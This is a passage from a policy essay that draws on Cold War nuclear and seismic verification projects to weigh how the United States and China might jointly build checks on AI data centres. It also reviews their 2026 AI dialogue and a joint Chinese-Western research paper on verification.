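Alongside these official projects, weapons scientists visited one another. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore travelled to the closed Russian cities where their counterparts designed warheads. The American and Russian laboratories soon began joint physics experiments, and from 1994 they worked together on securing nuclear material, which had become less well protected as the Russian state ran short of money. The scientists also studied ways to confirm that a warhead had been dismantled.

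The practical work on security progressed furthest. The United States paid for fences, detectors and accounting systems at Russian sites, and Russian institutes supplied much of the labour and some of the equipment. Both governments wanted these sites secured because stolen plutonium would have threatened either of them. Methods for verifying dismantlement had no comparable user and did not move beyond research.

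The wider relationship lasted about twenty years, then broke down quickly over an unrelated dispute, despite the friendships among the scientists. In 2013 the two governments signed an agreement that would have opened more of their nuclear laboratories to joint research. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted visits and meetings. At the end of that year Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept most of its help with nuclear security, and in 2016 Russia suspended the research agreement.

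The exchange with China was shorter. American laboratories and China's nuclear weapons academy began a programme in the mid-1990s on arms control verification, export controls, and protecting and accounting for nuclear material. In July 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated a system for guarding and tracking such material. The following spring, a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The programme then stopped. Although the subjects it covered were unclassified, politicians in Washington had little to gain by defending visits between weapons laboratories.

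The two governments later resumed some cooperation on the narrower subject of nuclear security, and built a training centre for it in Beijing that opened in 2016. Protecting nuclear material from theft was easier to defend than discussing how to inspect warheads. Britain's AWE took up the more sensitive subject in 2014, when it held a technical exchange on verification with Chinese weapons scientists. The exchange is useful evidence that these scientists would discuss verification with a NATO country. But it did not lead to any publicly known joint device, and Britain was a much less important rival to China than the United States was.

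These cases suggest that a US–China project on AI hardware could end because of an event unrelated to its work. In November 2026 spying allegations connected with Nvidia led to arguments in Washington over chip restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had not come up when the two presidents met, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A joint team whose members visited each other's chip laboratories would have been harder to keep out of the argument. Published designs and separate copies of the equipment would at least give each side a basis for continuing if the visits stopped.

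### Twenty years of seismic rehearsals

Daley cites the seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban as proof that technical work can come before political agreement. Their Group of Scientific Experts is the best argument against delaying the engineering until governments are ready.

The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in 1976 on a Swedish proposal. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Its task was to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. The group had no authority to negotiate a ban or to decide whether a tremor was a violation. This kept the scientists away from the most divisive questions and made it easier for governments to let them continue.

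They tested their ideas in increasingly large trials. The first large one, in late 1984, involved 37 countries. Stations sent simple measurements, such as a seismic wave's arrival time and strength, over a network built for weather reports. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington combined them into lists of earthquakes and explosions. The trial worked, but analysts often could not tell from such brief measurements which signals came from the same event.

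By the second trial, in 1991, computers and communications had improved enough for stations to send full recordings. There were now four centres, including one in Canberra, and each analysed the data. It was reassuring that rivals processed the same data separately, but reconciling their results took a lot of work. For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group used a single international centre near Washington. Countries could still analyse the recordings themselves and dispute the centre's findings. People who want several independent groups of computers to check AI workloads may face the same choice between reassurance and speed.

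Negotiations on a comprehensive ban had started a year earlier, in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By then the third trial had been running for 20 months, and the negotiators could base the treaty's seismic network on a system already in operation. If the scientists had waited for formal talks, a tested system would probably not have been ready in time.

But the seismologists did not bring about the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, for reasons that went well beyond seismology, and the negotiations followed. For most of its existence, the group worked with no ban in prospect. Cliff and colleagues quote Gallagher's warning that, without reliable political guidance, experts either avoid the core controversies or propose solutions that policymakers do not support. The group mostly avoided the controversies, which helped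 it survive for two decades but left diplomats to settle how many inspections were enough.

Seismology was also an unusually easy subject to share. Stations that detect nuclear tests also record earthquakes, so countries had a scientific reason to run them and exchange the results. Seismic recordings don't reveal a country's weapon designs, but the traffic inside an AI data centre is far more revealing. AI researchers could copy the group's method most directly for measurements that reveal little, such as a building's power use, and for synthetic records, which nobody needs to protect.

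Much of those twenty years was spent waiting for better computers and for the politics to change. The three trials themselves would fit Daley's proposal for AI, which is to test in short rounds, with more sites added each round.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China already have the beginnings of a political channel. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue, two years after the last official talks on the subject, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Asia Society noted that China had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement.

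The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended excluding chip export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models.

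At a three-day summit in Washington the same month, the presidents agreed to set up the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

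On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

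The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, whatever AI was used. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

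This is more contact than the two countries had a year earlier, but it gives engineers very little to build. An incident channel mainly needs staff who answer it and definitions of what to report. The military pledge would be extremely hard to verify. A network tap might show which model produced a recommendation, but not whether an officer considered it before approving it. Neither commitment limits the training or use of AI in a way that a device in a data centre could check.

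The wording of a promise can make it impossible to verify. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an earlier pledge by the United States and China not to steal secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither side would accept the other's judgement of its intent. ChinaTalk recommends a working group on one or two narrow subjects, like the one that dealt with nuclear command in 2024. If the group took up verification, it would do best to start with an observable claim, such as which model a particular cluster is running.

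One Chinese expert, whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina, set three conditions for talks with the United States. First, she wanted the two sides to exchange information on incidents and on methods for testing models, and said that China would not let Washington define the framework alone. Second, she wanted the talks to focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems, rather than become an excuse to treat all civilian AI as a security matter. Third, global AI governance had to include developing countries. The first two conditions would fit a small joint project with agreed tests, but would be much harder to reconcile with IFP's plan, in which Americans develop the first equipment at home.

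### A Chinese and Western proposal

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI risk, published the joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The twelve do not speak for their governments, but it matters that people on both sides could agree on a public text about checking each other's AI.

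Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries might achieve on AI. They first discuss how negotiators could turn a broad aim into a claim concrete enough to verify. For example, negotiators could replace "keep AI safe", which an inspector cannot measure, with "this data centre runs only models that have passed these tests". Norway and the United Kingdom came to a similar view through their work on the detector.

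The paper groups the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. A zero-knowledge proof seems to belong in the second group and a network tap in the third. Using the methods together is attractive to rivals because a state that got around one would still have to get past the others. It also lets the two countries start with whichever method is least sensitive.

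On joint research, Shih and colleagues set out considerations for "mutually trusted R&D". Their modest aim is to support dialogue and learning now, so that the two countries are better prepared if more capable AI calls for stronger measures. They acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

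That last condition is the hardest to meet, because researchers can write a specification on their own but cannot license the export of a circuit, open a commercial data centre to inspectors or promise that the inspectors may return. The paper also provides less independent support for joint research than its contributors' two nationalities suggest, since Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues that ranked verification among the safer subjects for rivals to cooperate on. The Chinese contribution is still new evidence, because the earlier case for cooperation came largely from Western institutions.

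### What separated success from failure

The nuclear projects differed in whether both sides accepted inspection, whether the equipment had an agreed job, and whether a government stood behind it.

| Project | Did both sides open up? | What was the equipment for? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes, one test each | A treaty signed in 1974 | A new protocol and regular rights to measure |
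| X-ray machine at Votkinsk | Yes, one plant each | The 1987 missile treaty | Inspectors used it |
| Monitors on Russian uranium | Yes, though the work differed | A fuel sale | Continuous use until 2013 |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes, many countries shared data | A possible test ban | The basis of the treaty's seismic network |
| Trilateral Initiative | Both planned to | Surplus material that neither had committed | Prototypes and a model agreement |
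| US–Chinese laboratory exchange | Only for unclassified subjects | No agreed inspection | Stopped in 1999 |

Reciprocity helped most when each side could see what it was getting. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured a nuclear test in Nevada four weeks before Americans measured one in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet hosts might have faced any restriction they imposed. But reciprocity did not save the Trilateral Initiative, in which both the United States and Russia would have accepted inspectors. It can also become an obstacle. In the test-ban talks of the late 1970s, Moscow wanted Britain to accept as many seismic stations as the Soviet Union, although Britain is a tiny fraction of its size. An American–Chinese project might do better to give both sides the same rights than the same number of devices.

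Having a specific purpose seems to have mattered more. The engineers of 1988 knew the limit was 150 kilotons, so they could work out how accurate their cables had to be. The uranium monitors likewise had a known flow to measure. The seismologists are a partial exception, because they had no treaty for most of those twenty years, but they always knew what sort of event they were trying to detect. The Trilateral Initiative also had a specific technical purpose, but neither government had decided to put any particular plutonium under inspection.

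That decision could come only from a political mandate, and how strong the mandate had to be depended on the stage of the work. A modest mandate from a conference was enough for the seismologists to meet, exchange data and run trials. Putting foreign engineers beside a bomb required an agreement that the two foreign ministers signed at a summit. The 2026 dialogue on AI might be enough to authorise a trial on open-weight models, but it is nowhere near enough to authorise inspecting a leading company's data centre.

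The other difference is whether both sides could see the data. In all four successes they could see at least the part that decided the answer, so if a reading seemed wrong, they could argue about the measurement. The Trilateral devices hid their data because the objects were secret, so any argument would have been about the device itself. This favours starting a US–China project with the outside of the data centre, where power meters and counts of cables and chips produce numbers that both teams can examine. Re-executing a company's secret model behind a barrier would come later, since rivals have worked on verification with hidden data but have not yet succeeded at it.
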